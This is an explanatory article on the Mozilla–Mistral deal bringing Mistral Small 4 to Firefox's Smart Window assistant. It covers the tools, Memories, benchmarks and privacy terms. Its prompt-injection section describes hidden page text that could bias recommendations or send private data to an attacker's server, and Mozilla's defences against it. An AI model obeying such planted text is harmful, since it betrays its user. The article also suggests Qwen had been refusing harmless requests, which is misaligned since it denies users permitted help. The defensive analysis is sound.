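# Mistral models in Firefox Smart Window: the Mozilla–Mistral partnership of September 2026

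## What did Mozilla and Mistral announce?

Smart Window is an optional browsing mode in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. It provides a separate kind of window with a built-in AI assistant that answers questions, works with open tabs and finds pages in the browsing history. On 16 September 2026, Mozilla and the French AI company Mistral announced that Mistral Small 4, one of Mistral's language models, would become one of the models that can write the assistant's replies. As broader aims, Mozilla cited competition between AI providers and Mistral cited "sovereign AI", a contested term for AI that a country, an institution or a person can use without depending on foreign suppliers.

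Mozilla can refer to the Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox, or to the charity that owns it, the Mozilla Foundation. Mistral is a Paris company that Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, founded with two colleagues in 2023. It develops AI models and sells them mostly to other businesses. Its website lists ASML, HSBC and TotalEnergies among its customers.

A large language model, or simply a model, is an AI system that reads text and writes a reply. The text it reads is called the prompt. In a browser assistant, the prompt contains the user's question, standing instructions and often material from the pages the user has open. Producing the reply is called inference. Training is the earlier and much longer process that sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Some companies keep these numbers private, but those of an open-weight model are published,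 so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. Mistral has published open-weight models since its first release.

### From the sidebar to Smart Window

Firefox offered access to Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, before Smart Window existed. In March 2025, Firefox 136 introduced an updated sidebar whose tools included, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2025), "an AI chatbot of your choice". Le Chat was one of the choices. The sidebar opened the chatbot company's own website beside the page, so people who chose Le Chat used Mistral's service directly. In Smart Window, Mozilla builds the assistant itself and uses the model as a component.

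Mozilla announced the new mode in November 2025 under the name AI Window. By March 2026, it was replacing that name. In a progress report on Nightly, the test version of Firefox, Mozilla (2026) listed one change that renamed the relevant settings from "aiwindow" to "smartwindow" and another that required an account to open the window. Testing began with a small number of people from a waiting list, whom Mozilla employee laustin invited in *Smart Window Beta Feedback*, a post on the company's forum.

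A wider beta followed with Firefox 150, in English, for users in the United States and Canada. Firefox 150 came out on 21 April 2026, according to *Firefox 150 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) on MDN, Mozilla's documentation site for web developers. Access was still limited, and It's FOSS's *I Tried Firefox Smart Window, and It Won Me Over a Little* describes the beta as pre-production quality but "more capable than I expected".

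By August the assistant had gained live web search through a company called Exa, suggested groups for related tabs, one-click removal of duplicate tabs and a view of the browsing history, according to bkidane's *What's new in Smart Window*, another staff post on the forum. Smart Window was still an English-language beta in two countries. When a user wrote that they looked forward to seeing it elsewhere, the Firefox team replied with a timetable: France in September, the United Kingdom and Germany later in the year, and other major European markets in 2027.

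Smart Window reached France on schedule. Mozilla's *155.0 Firefox Release* (2026) lists it as available from 1 September to "all users in the USA, Canada, and France", but also describes a progressive rollout, in which some people see a feature before others. Users had to opt in and needed a Mozilla account. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reported that they could choose among models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google. Going by that list, the first French users could choose Chinese or American models, but not a European one.

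Smart Window opened to France fifteen days before the announcement with Mistral, although Mozilla's post of 16 September presents the two as a single step. They seem to have been one project inside Mozilla. *Firefox 155 release information* (2026), a Mozilla wiki page for the volunteers who answer users' questions, has a single entry for "Smart window expansion to France and Mistral update", with six help articles to write or revise. The French launch was evidently the occasion for bringing in a French supplier, but the launch did not depend on having one.

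### Two accounts of one agreement

Mozilla and Mistral each published a post on 16 September. Both posts include the same statements from Mensch and from Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the chief executive of the Mozilla Corporation, but the rest of the text differs considerably.

| | Mozilla | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | Mistral Small 4 | "Mistral models", none named |
| Its role | A new model; users can still choose many others | Smart Window "is now powered by" Mistral; later, Mistral "will help power" it |
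| Where | United States, Canada, France | France and North America |
| Where next | "additional European expansion" later in 2026 | United Kingdom and Germany later in 2026 |
| Languages | Official support for French; multilingual performance counted in the selection | Tuning on regional languages and dialects, none named |
| Users' data | No specific terms | No saving of conversations on Mozilla's servers by default; zero data retention by partners |
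| Main argument | Competition and choice among AI providers | Open distribution, local languages, user control, sovereign AI |

The two announcements differ most on the model's role. Mistral's opening lines give the impression that Smart Window now runs only on Mistral's models, although the wording weakens from "powered by" to "help power" within the same paragraph. Mozilla, whose version is accurate, promises a choice of other models in every country where the beta is available. A user in the forum thread that bkidane began also thanked the team for adding Mistral Small 4 "as an option". The phrase "powered by" can't fairly be attributed to Mistral's marketing alone, because the post on Mistral's website carries the byline "By Mistral and Mozilla".

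Mozilla does not present itself as neutral among the models, writing that it can "integrate and recommend Mistral without removing user choice". The value of that recommendation to Mistral depends on its model's position in the menu, and above all on whether it is the default, the model users get without choosing. Neither post identifies the default model.

Mozilla is more cautious than Mistral about naming the next countries, though their plans differ little. Mozilla's post commits only to further expansion in Europe, but its staff had already named the United Kingdom and Germany on the forum, with the same timing that Mistral gives. Mistral is less precise about geography elsewhere. It uses "North America" to mean two countries, and writes that the partnership extends its work on local languages to Firefox users "worldwide". In September 2026, Smart Window was open to users in only three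 countries, and only in Firefox for desktop computers, according to Mozilla's help page *Get started with Smart Window*.

The claims about language are also vague. Mozilla writes that the two companies treated multilingual and multicultural tuning "as a core model feature" rather than just adapting a product designed for English speakers. Mistral describes ongoing work on its models in general, which it is tuning on regional languages and dialects so that answers fit people's local context. Neither company explains whether Firefox uses a special version of Mistral Small 4 or the publicly released one. French is the only language other than English that either post connects with Smart Window.

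Mozilla calls the partnership's product an "open-source AI model alternative" to the browsers of the large technology companies. Mistral also uses "open source", but it describes what it has released as "open weight", which is a narrower term. A company can publish a model's weights without publishing the training data and code that produced them, and many people in the open-source movement would not call such a model open source. The distinction makes little day-to-day difference to Firefox users, but it matters more to anyone who wants to inspect how the model came to answer as it does.

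Only Mistral's post contains concrete privacy promises, including a commitment by Mozilla's partners not to keep requests or replies. The word "privacy" appears only once in the argument of Mozilla's post, in the quotation from Mensch. The omission may not be significant, since Mozilla describes its data practices elsewhere and bkidane's post had set them out some weeks earlier.

### Terms the companies did not disclose

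Neither announcement mentions money. Mozilla may be buying inference from Mistral like any other business customer, in which case every question a user asks costs Mozilla money. Or Mistral may be paying Mozilla, in cash or discounted computing, for access to Firefox's users. These arrangements would give Mozilla different reasons to recommend the model, and the posts don't show whether one or a mix of both applies.

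The length of the contract is also unknown, though this matters somewhat less because Mistral Small 4's weights are already public. If the partnership ended, Mozilla could in principle keep running the model on its own computers or another supplier's. It would have no such assurance about Mistral's later models, which Mistral could decide not to publish.

Smart Window's menu includes other companies' models, so Mistral is not its only supplier. It is unclear whether Mistral can offer the same service to a rival browser, or whether Mozilla has agreed to favour Mistral over other European developers. The companies call the arrangement a "partnership" throughout, but in business that word can describe anything from a joint investment to an ordinary supply contract.

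Mozilla said it selected Mistral Small 4 after evaluating how the model performed in Smart Window, and that multilingual performance was "an important part of the fit". The announcement included no scores and did not name the models Mozilla compared, the tasks it used or the languages it tested. The evaluation may have been thorough, but the announcement does not show whether Mistral Small 4 performed best, or whether it was good enough and had other advantages, such as its price or Mistral's nationality.

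### The position in December 2026

Firefox 155 was the first version on a new schedule of two releases a month. The browser reached version 161 on 24 November, according to MDN's *Firefox 161 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026).

Smart Window has continued to gain features in that time. Firefox 159, released at the end of October, added the ability to watch web pages for changes, according to Schäfer's *Mozilla Firefox 159* on the German technology site ComputerBase. The user types a command in the chat and describes a change, such as a lower price or the return of a sold-out product, and Firefox sends a desktop notification when it happens. Mozilla released this gradually as well, and at least one user complained on the forum after searching the Firefox 159 settings for advertised Smart Window features that Mozilla had not yet switched on for that installation.

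Mistral promised that Smart Window would launch in the United Kingdom and Germany in 2026, but both launches were probably still to come on 5 December. *Firefox 160 release brings new floating 'mini window' mode* (Sneddon, 2026) lists one change to Smart Window and no new market. *Firefox 161 brings classic theme options, smarter VPN* (Sneddon, 2026) doesn't mention Smart Window, and Mozilla's *161.0.1 Firefox Release* (2026), dated 2 December, lists only fixes. Mozilla could open the service in a new country without tying it to a numbered version, but it put the French launch in the first line of its release notes, and one would expect similar treatment for the United Kingdom and Germany.

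Smart Window also appears to still be in beta. Both companies called it a beta on 16 September, and Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) did the same eight days later. The reports on Firefox 160 and 161 don't mention a finished version, which Mozilla would have had good reason to advertise. They don't mention a change of model either, so Mistral Small 4 is probably still the Mistral model on offer.

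Organize Tabs, which sorts related tabs into groups, became available in French with Firefox 160 on 10 November. This was the only change to Smart Window in that version, and it came almost eight weeks after Mozilla's September announcement of official French-language support. French users could already use the assistant in their own language, but until then they did not have a French version of Organize Tabs, one of the functions Mozilla had promoted most prominently over the summer.

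## How does Smart Window answer a request?

The language model writes the assistant's replies, but Firefox controls what the model can read. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to "compare the five different black sneakers I looked at last week". If the user has since closed those pages, Firefox has to find them again and pass their text to the model before the model can compare the sneakers.

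### From question to answer

The user types the request into the Smart Bar, which is both the address bar and the chat box. A small model on the user's computer classifies the request as a chat or a search. Searches go to the user's usual search engine, though the assistant may first reword them using earlier chats, browsing context or Memories. Memories are short statements about the user's interests that Smart Window stores on the device. Mozilla treats the sneaker request as a chat.

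Firefox then builds the prompt, adding the date, details of the current tab and any Memories that seem relevant. According to Mozilla's help page, the assistant in the sidebar automatically uses the page on screen as context, and the user can add other recent tabs by typing @. For a question about a place, Firefox may also use the user's approximate location. Mozilla's source code from December 2026 derives this location from the user's IP address and reduces it to city, region and country.

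Firefox sends the prompt to the Mozilla proxy, a server that forwards it to the provider of the chosen model. The provider sees Mozilla's internet address instead of the user's.

In the privacy notice, Mozilla describes this as a single trip: the assistant finds the relevant pages, adds their text to the prompt and sends everything off. Firefox's published source code shows more back and forth. The model can respond to a prompt with a tool call, a structured request for Firefox to run a particular function and send back the result. Going by Mozilla's code from April 2026, the sneaker request needs about three passes through the model:

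1. The model asks Firefox to search the browsing history for black sneakers between two dates, which it works out from the current date in the prompt. Firefox returns up to 15 results.
2. The model picks out the five product pages and asks for their contents. Firefox reads any page that is still open in a Smart Window, loads the others in the background and returns about 10,000 characters of text from each.
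3. The model writes the comparison, with links to the pages it used.

Firefox loads the background pages with the user's credentials, so a shop where the user is signed in may return a page showing their name or a member's price. The model receives whatever text Firefox extracts. Users can keep a page out of such searches by deleting it from their history or bookmarks.

If the pages and the model's training don't contain the answer, as when the user asks whether a pair is on sale elsewhere, the assistant searches the web through Exa, the search company that Mozilla brought in over the summer. Mozilla sends Exa the query without identifiers that link it to the user, and the model uses the pages that come back. In April, the assistant instead opened the browser's default search engine in the user's tab, waited up to 15 seconds for the page to load and another two for it to settle, and copied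 the text. According to Mozilla's release notes for Firefox 155, an answer with Exa takes "roughly 1/5" of the time it did before.

The assistant shows its reply along with any Memories included in the prompt, and the user can rerun the request without them. Chats have a daily limit, which resets at midnight Eastern Time, usually 6 a.m. in France.

### How the model chooses a tool

The April code defines five tools:

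| Tool | What Firefox returns | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| get_open_tabs | Titles and addresses of tabs open in Smart Windows, most recently viewed first | 15 tabs |
| search_browsing_history | Past pages that match a phrase, a period or both | 15 results |
| get_page_content | The text of one or more web pages | About 10,000 characters a page |
| run_search | The text of a web search results page | About 15,000 characters |
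| get_user_memories | The user's saved Memories | Meant for questions such as "What do you know about me?" |

Firefox sends the model a short description of each tool along with the prompt. The model chooses among them by generating text, as it does when it answers, so it can choose badly. Mozilla tries to steer it with rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every chat. In the system prompts of March 2026, Mozilla directs the model to search the history when a user mentions "yesterday" or "last week", and to list the open tabs when the question is clearly about what is open now. When asked to summarise "this page", the model should call get_page_content and never search the web. If the user is already looking at search results on the same subject, the model should read those before searching again.

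The model should answer general questions, such as how photosynthesis works, without using a tool. This saves time because each tool call requires another pass through the model. Long conversations also add work to each pass, and by December Mozilla had added code that removes duplicate copies of a page from the prompt.

The limit of 15 results is a security measure as well as a practical one. Mozilla's programmers warn in a code comment that without it, a manipulated model could leak a user's entire history. Neither the model nor the user can raise the limit, because Mozilla wrote it into the code and requires a security review to change it.

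### What the system prompt requires

Mozilla writes separate prompts for different models. Mozilla's *AI Window Prompts* describes a collection in which each record covers one function and one model, and Firefox picks the record that fits. In code from January 2026, Firefox looks for prompts first in a remotely updated collection and falls back on copies inside the browser. Mozilla can therefore rewrite the assistant's instructions without releasing a new version of Firefox.

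The March prompts for Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss predate the Mistral partnership by six months. They are good evidence of how Mozilla wants the assistant to behave, but weaker evidence of the exact instructions Mistral Small 4 receives.

Both prompts identify the assistant as Smart Window, "an AI browsing assistant built into Firefox by Mozilla". If a user asks which model it uses, the assistant must answer honestly. It may use "I" and "you", but must not act as a companion or express emotions, opinions or consciousness.

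The Qwen prompt requires a link beside every claim that comes from a tool, with a label of two to five words and the exact address that the tool returned. The model must not invent an address or cite a page that it did not retrieve in the current turn. In the sneaker comparison, each price should therefore link to the shop that charges it. The comparison can't be a table, because the chat window of March 2026 could not display one.

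Mozilla also lists requests that the assistant must refuse, such as those for hate speech, disinformation, instructions for making weapons, or help exposing private information. In the Qwen prompt, Mozilla also warns against refusing too much. The model should answer questions about fictional characters, for example, and should not refuse a harmless request because it contains the word "jailbreak". The corresponding part of the gpt-oss prompt has no such warning, which suggests that Mozilla added it because Qwen had been refusing too often. Mistral's model may well have needed its own corrections.

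According to Mozilla's prompt, the Qwen model's training data ends in July 2024, so the model must search for the weather, sports scores, product prices, shop opening hours and the names of current office holders, even when it seems able to answer without searching. It must also search before giving guidance on health, law or money, and begin that guidance with a sentence saying that it isn't professional advice. After a search, it should rely only on the results and existing Memories, and tell the user when the results are limited.

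These rules reduce errors but don't eliminate them. A limit in Firefox's code applies regardless of what the model writes, but a rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Mozilla acknowledges in a May 2026 help page, *Is Smart Window safe and private*, that no safeguard can completely prevent harmful replies. Before using a model, Mozilla sends it prompts designed to provoke such replies and counts how often it refuses.

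### How Memories work

Memories let the assistant consider interests the user hasn't mentioned in the chat. One invented example in Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* is "Researches local hiking trails". With that Memory in the prompt, the model might give more weight to the soles when it compares the sneakers.

Smart Window draws on chats in Smart Window and browsing in both Smart and Classic windows, and users can switch each source on or off separately. It never uses Private Windows. At first setup, Firefox may go back through up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever comes first, so the assistant can already have Memories from weeks of browsing when a new user starts. Mozilla later added the controls for both sources to the setup screens, where people can see them before they start.

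By default, Firefox sends the activity to a Mozilla server, which infers the interests and returns them for storage on the user's computer. Firefox looks for new Memories after the user has visited at least 30 new pages or sent at least ten new messages, or when the subjects of recent browsing change noticeably. It also waits between rounds, and restarting the browser does not reset the waiting period.

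A Memory expires after a limited time unless later activity suggests that it is still relevant. Mozilla does not specify the period in its privacy notice. Users can delete Memories sooner, one at a time or all together, but deleting the browsing history leaves them in place. Switching off learning stops Firefox from creating new Memories, though the assistant continues to use existing ones. Switching Memories off for a single chat keeps them out of the replies, but Firefox may still create new ones from that conversation.

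The assistant can't save a Memory on request, so in the Qwen prompt Mozilla forbids false promises such as "I'll remember this for you next time".

Mozilla filters out sensitive subjects such as health, finance and legal matters, but on its product page, *Built for getting stuff done*, it promises only to "always try" to do so. Smart Window runs small models on the device to personalise replies and search history, so computers with less than 4 GB of available memory don't get personalised replies and may have more limited history searches.

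### From reading pages to filling in forms

In January 2026, Mozilla's code gave the model only three tools, which let it list tabs, search the browsing history and read pages. By March it could also search the web, but the system prompt still barred it from clicking, typing, buying anything, submitting forms or changing settings. If a user asked it to complete a purchase, it was supposed to decline and offer to compare the options.

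The tab functions added over the summer also let the assistant make changes in the browser. A user can now type "Close my tabs about travel" and the assistant will close them. Some of this work doesn't involve the large language model. Organize Tabs uses a small model that runs on the user's computer and reads only the tabs' titles.

Mozilla wrote in its August blog post *Smart Window* that it was working on help with online forms. Its September help page still listed form filling among the things the assistant couldn't do. Mozilla's 7 October roadmap, *See what's next for Firefox*, included Smart Form Fill, alerts when a web page changes and a way to return to unfinished tasks. Mendes (2026) reported in *Firefox’s Smart Window gets form autofill and website monitoring* that Mozilla announced the form filling and page monitoring on 27 October.

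Smart Form Fill completes forms with information from the user's open tabs, according to *Firefox can now fill out boring forms and monitor websites for you* (Agarwal, 2026). Firefox has long been able to fill in a saved name or address. For someone returning the sneakers, the new feature could copy the order number from the confirmation page into the shop's returns form. The December code includes a dialog where the user picks which tabs Firefox may use, and a review stage for the form.

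Unlike the rest of Smart Window, page monitoring runs the model without a new request from the user. Firefox stores the user's instruction with the page's address and a schedule. According to Mozilla's notes on the code, Firefox sends the instruction and the page's text to the model at each check and records the result. Users can edit, pause or delete these monitors, and Mozilla limits their number. Firefox itself runs the schedule, so the checks presumably stop while the browser is closed.

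Choosing Mistral for chats may not mean that its model also handles form filling or page monitoring, because Mozilla's code can assign a different model to each function. According to DoNews' *Firefox推出AI表单填写与网站监控新功能*, an automatically generated news summary, form filling uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, page monitoring uses Qwen, and both are open only to English-language testers in the United States and Canada. Such a summary is weak evidence, but if it is right, the French users for whom Mozilla brought in Mistral had neither function at launch.

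Mozilla is probably still developing Smart Window. Its December code also contains parts for "Smart Pages", which the assistant generates from a conversation and Firefox stores. Mozilla often adds code to Firefox well before releasing the feature, and sometimes never releases it.

### Prompt injection

A web page can contain text that visitors never notice, such as white letters on a white background. If one of the five sneaker shops hides an instruction there to recommend its own pair, the model receives that instruction in the same prompt as the user's question and may follow it. This attack, called prompt injection, works because current models can't reliably tell a legitimate command from text that only provides information, which PrivacySavvy's *Mozilla Fixes Firefox AI Flaw that could Leak Email Verification Codes* identifies as the root of the problem.

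More seriously, the hidden text might instruct the model to add private information from the conversation to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and open that address. The server would then receive the information as part of the request, even if the page were blank.

Mozilla's safety page lists three defences against prompt injection: reducing the places where it can occur, labelling conversations that contain risky material, and using techniques to help the model distinguish instructions from data.

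Page titles are the clearest example of how Firefox reduces the places for an attack. Any website can write what it likes in a title, and titles appear in many chats. Firefox cuts them to 100 characters and then doesn't count them as untrusted. In the April code, Mozilla's programmers did not expect such a short text to hold a successful attack. They were more cautious in a comment in the December code, writing that these cuts "limit (but do not remove)" the danger. The caution is sensible, since an order to recommend a particular shop fits easily into 100 characters.

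The labels are a firmer barrier, because Firefox enforces them in code. Each conversation can have two labels, one for private data and one for untrusted input, and neither can be removed once set. When a conversation has both, Firefox will not load any new page in the background unless the user has mentioned its address. Pages already open in a Smart Window remain readable, because reading them sends nothing out.

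In a new chat, the sneaker request works. The history search adds only the private label, so Firefox can still load the five shop pages. Firefox applies new labels after a whole batch of tool calls has finished, so loading the first shop's page doesn't block the other four. But the conversation then has both labels. If the user next asks about the boots they looked at last month, the April code would let the assistant find those pages in the history but not open them. The user would have to open or mention the pages, or start a new chat.

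The labels restrict where the model can send requests, but they do little to prevent a dishonest recommendation, since a hidden instruction on a shop's page can still bias the comparison. The April code also exempted web searches from the check, on the assumption that the search provider was trustworthy. Another layer of Mozilla's code keeps a list of trusted addresses for each tab and checks tool calls and links in replies against it.

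To help the model distinguish instructions from data, Firefox tags text from web pages as untrusted, and the system prompt explains how to treat it. This is probably the weakest of the defences, since it relies on the very model the attacker is trying to mislead. It may also work better with some models than with others. Mozilla's safety page gives no success rates for any of the defences, so users can't compare Mistral Small 4 with the alternatives on this point.

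Outside research gives reason for caution, though it doesn't measure Smart Window's defences. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides a typical AI browser into four zones that deserve different levels of trust: the chat, the servers of outside companies such as the model provider, the websites a person uses, and the wider internet. Ordinary browsers use the same-origin policy to stop one site from reading another's data. An assistant that puts text from several sites into one prompt weakens that protection. Mozilla's labels restore part of it by blocking new background requests once private and untrusted material have mixed.

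A flaw in an older Firefox feature shows that the danger is practical. In June 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that when users asked the browser's AI chatbot feature to summarise a page, Firefox sent the page's title along with the selected text and its own instructions. An attacker could hide commands in the title and use them to expose login codes from a user's email. Mozilla confirmed the problem and added protection, though PrivacySavvy reported that risks remained. Neither report shows that the attack worked in Smart Window, which shortens titles and has the other defences. However, the attack used a kind of text that Smart Window does not label as untrusted.

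The functions Mozilla added in October give attackers more targets. Hidden text on a monitored page could trigger a false alert or suppress a real one while the user isn't watching. Form filling is meant to carry information from one website to another, so much of its safety depends on which tabs the user selects and how carefully they read the form before sending it.

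## What is Mistral Small 4, and why did Mozilla choose it?

Mistral Small 4 is an open-weight language model that Mistral released on 16 March 2026, six months before the partnership with Mozilla. It accepts text and images and produces text. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Mistral AI, 2026) presents it as a single model for everyday chat, step-by-step reasoning, image analysis and programming, work that previously needed several models.

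Mistral published the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone run, modify and sell it. Smart Window already offered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has the same licence, so openness alone can't explain why Mozilla added Mistral's model.

### Context length and reasoning

Mistral Small 4 can process about 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, a limit known as its context window. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, equates this to about 384 A4 pages in its profile *Mistral Small 4*.

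Smart Window needs far less than Mistral Small 4's full context window. The five shop pages in the sneaker comparison come to about 50,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token in English, that is about 12,500 tokens, or a twentieth of the window. gpt-oss-120b's window is half as long and would also hold the five pages easily.

A setting called reasoning effort matters more. At "none", the model answers immediately, while at "high" it first works through the problem in writing, which improves its results on difficult tasks but makes the user wait. Mozilla and Mistral did not say in their announcements which setting Smart Window uses.

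### Mixture of experts

Mistral Small 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 119 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, whereas a conventional "dense" model uses all of its parameters for every token.

A language model processes each token through many layers in turn. In a mixture-of-experts layer, separate blocks of parameters called experts do much of the computation. Mistral Small 4 has 128 experts, and a small component called a router picks the four that seem most useful for each token. Another expert runs for every token, according to vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide to running the model on one's own servers. The layer combines the experts' results and passes them on, and the next router makes its own selection.

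The word "expert" is a little misleading. The division of labour between experts develops during training. Nobody assigns it, and it often doesn't match any subject a person would recognise, such as French or cooking.

Mistral AI's model card, *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, a technical description for people who download the model, states that 6.5 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active for each token, or about one in 18. The release post rounds the active figure to 6 billion, or 8 billion with the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. Since a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, each token takes about 13 billion operations, while a dense model of the same size would need about 238 billion.

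The design reduces computation but not memory use, because the model may use any of the experts for the next token and the operator has to keep them all loaded. In a March review reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, Artificial Analysis put the weights at about 119 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. The model therefore suits an online service, where many users share one loaded copy, much better than a laptop.

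Mistral Small 4 is five times as large as its predecessor, Mistral Small 3.2, a dense model with 24 billion parameters, but it uses only about a quarter as many parameters for each token. Mistral AI reports that the new model handles three times as many requests per second as Mistral Small 3 on servers set up for volume, and finishes a reply in 40% less time on servers set up for speed. Operators have to choose between those set-ups, so they won't get both gains in full.

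Using fewer active parameters should also help a model generate text faster. Artificial Analysis measured 172 tokens a second for Mistral Small 4 and about 60 for Qwen3.5 397B, a larger model from Alibaba that uses 17 billion parameters per token. Some of that gap may come from the hardware each company runs its model on.

### Published results and independent tests

Mistral published comparisons of Mistral Small 4 with competing models on three tests, with reasoning switched on: AA-LCR (questions about long documents), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics). Mistral reports that Small 4 matched or beat gpt-oss-120b on all three while writing much shorter answers. On AA-LCR, it scored 0.72 with answers of about 1,600 characters, while Qwen models needed 5,800 to 6,100 characters for comparable results.

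Only AA-LCR resembles the work of a browser assistant, and the independent result on it is much lower than Mistral's. Artificial Analysis, which created the test, ran it on Mistral Small 4. Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026) reproduces Artificial Analysis's April figures and gives a score of 44.7%. Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* gives 21.3% for the faster setting. Design for Online's *OpenAI* reproduces a figure of 50.7% for OpenAI's model, which puts it ahead of Mistral Small 4, the reverse of the order Mistral reported.

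The table shows these results along with three others from the same pages.

| Test | What the model has to do | Mistral Small 4, reasoning | Mistral Small 4, no reasoning | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents | 44.7% | 21.3% | 50.7% |
| τ²-Bench | Use tools during a conversation | 41.2% | 18.4% | 65.8% |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | 48.2% | 32.8% | 69% |
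| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 76.9% | 57.1% | 78.2% |

(Dataconomy prints the two science scores without their decimal points, as 769% and 571%.)

Mistral and Artificial Analysis may have used different versions of AA-LCR or graded the answers differently. Artificial Analysis's figures are better for choosing between models because it is not grading its own product.

The two models score almost the same on science, which matters little in a browser. They differ most in using tools and following instructions, both of which Smart Window requires for nearly every complicated request. Mistral AI advertises "best-in-class agentic capabilities" and strong adherence to system prompts, but these results support neither claim. Without reasoning, the model's scores on long documents and tool use fall by more than half.

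Mistral Small 4 did better than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. In the March review, Mistral's model scored −30 and OpenAI's scored −50. A later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, gives OpenAI's model −49. Both models are unreliable when they answer from memory, but Mistral's is less so, which is an advantage for the general questions that Smart Window is supposed to answer without searching.

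### How it compares in late 2026

Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an Intelligence Index. Mistral Small 4 scored 27 on it in March, 11 on a later version and 4 on the newest one. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis replaced the tests with harder ones, so scores are comparable only within the same version.

The newest version covers two of the three models that Smart Window offered before Mistral joined. The figures for the Mistral, OpenAI and Google models come from separate Artificial Analysis profiles, with Google's titled *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*.

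| Model | Parameters used per token | Index score | Time per test task | Wait for first word of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, reasoning | 6.5 billion of 119 billion | 4 | 1.7 minutes | 14.5 seconds |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 5.1 billion of 117 billion | 4 | 6.4 minutes | 10.2 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Not published | 6 | 0.8 minutes | 8.1 seconds |

These models score close together on the index because its tests are too hard for them. It now consists largely of long professional tasks, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0% on two of its tests, which cover automating business software and working in a computer terminal. A two-point difference matters little to someone who wants a web page summarised.

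The times are more informative. Mistral's model finished tasks almost four times as fast as OpenAI's, mainly because it wrote a third as much, and Google's was faster still. Mistral's was the cheapest of the three to run. Mozilla adopted Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Firefox 152, replacing an older version, and Google has since released a newer one. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, ten points above the independent result for Mistral Small 4, though that is Google's own figure.

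The third model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, is the largest and uses 22 billion parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis (2025) placed it ahead of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. That result is over a year old, and it may not hold for the version Mozilla offers, which answers without reasoning first.

The best models of late 2026 are much more capable. Google's closed model Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41 on the version of the index where Mistral Small 4 scored 11, according to Artificial Analysis. But Gemini took 21 seconds to produce its first token, compared with less than one for Mistral's model, and cost about 60 times as much per task.

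On 6 October, three weeks after the deal with Mozilla, Mistral released a preview of a much stronger model, Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Simon Willison, a software developer who reviews new models on his blog, reported that it scored 38, just behind the much smaller DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Mistral's previous large model, which Mistral Small 4 had beaten in March, scored 9. In *68 posts tagged “mistral”*, Willison (2026) still puts Mistral Large 4 "maybe about 6 months behind the frontier" and below Anthropic's leading Claude Fable models.

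Mistral Small 4 and the other models in Mozilla's menu are all small or fairly old models that a company can afford to run for large numbers of people. None of them was among the most capable models available, so that was not why Mozilla chose Mistral Small 4.

### French, German and regional languages

Mistral AI says the model supports "dozens of languages", and its model card names eleven, including French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch. Support can mean anything from producing understandable sentences to working as well as in English. Mistral gives no scores for individual languages in the text of its release post or model card.

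Codesota's *Mistral-Small-4* gives more specific results from an outside test of Polish language and culture. The model averaged 56.3% and ranked 101st of 165 entries, scoring 64% on history and geography, 56% on grammar and 52% on vocabulary. These are middling results for a European language with tens of millions of speakers. They can't be applied to French, which a French company has every reason to treat with more care, but they show that a European model isn't necessarily equally good at all European languages.

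Language models are generally trained on much more English than French or German text. They can write fluent French but still have gaps in their knowledge of French institutions, or make more mistakes in tasks with several steps. A useful test for Smart Window would give the model the same requests in each language and compare its choice of tools, its summaries and its factual accuracy. It would also mix languages, because French users often ask in French about a page in English.

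Mozilla's March 2026 Smart Window instructions for Qwen and gpt-oss give the rules and all the examples in English. A model using them with a French speaker has to recognize that "hier" and "la semaine dernière" call for the same history search as "yesterday" and "last week". It would also have to translate the fixed disclaimer for advice on health, law or money. Mozilla may have written French instructions before the launch in France. If it didn't, Mistral Small 4 has to follow English rules while talking to a French user, and a good score for written French would not measure how well it does that.

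The claim about regional languages is weaker than the claim about French. Mistral writes in its September post that it is building systems that "are trained and fine-tuned on regional languages, dialects and cultural context". It also writes, "We're fine-tuning our models on regional languages and dialects", which describes work in progress. Both statements are about Mistral's models in general.

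Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected material. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Small 4 in March. If Firefox uses that public version rather than a special one, its model can't include any fine-tuning Mistral did later.

The public documentation doesn't establish what happened before March. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026), a model description from the chip maker, which also distributes the model, marks the collection, labelling and properties of the training data as "Undisclosed". GitCode's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603-NVFP4*, a copy of the model card for a compressed version, lists 24 languages, including Ukrainian, Serbian and Nepali but not Breton, Occitan or Catalan. The list is incomplete, since it omits Dutch, but a company that had tuned its model for regional languages would probably name at least one.

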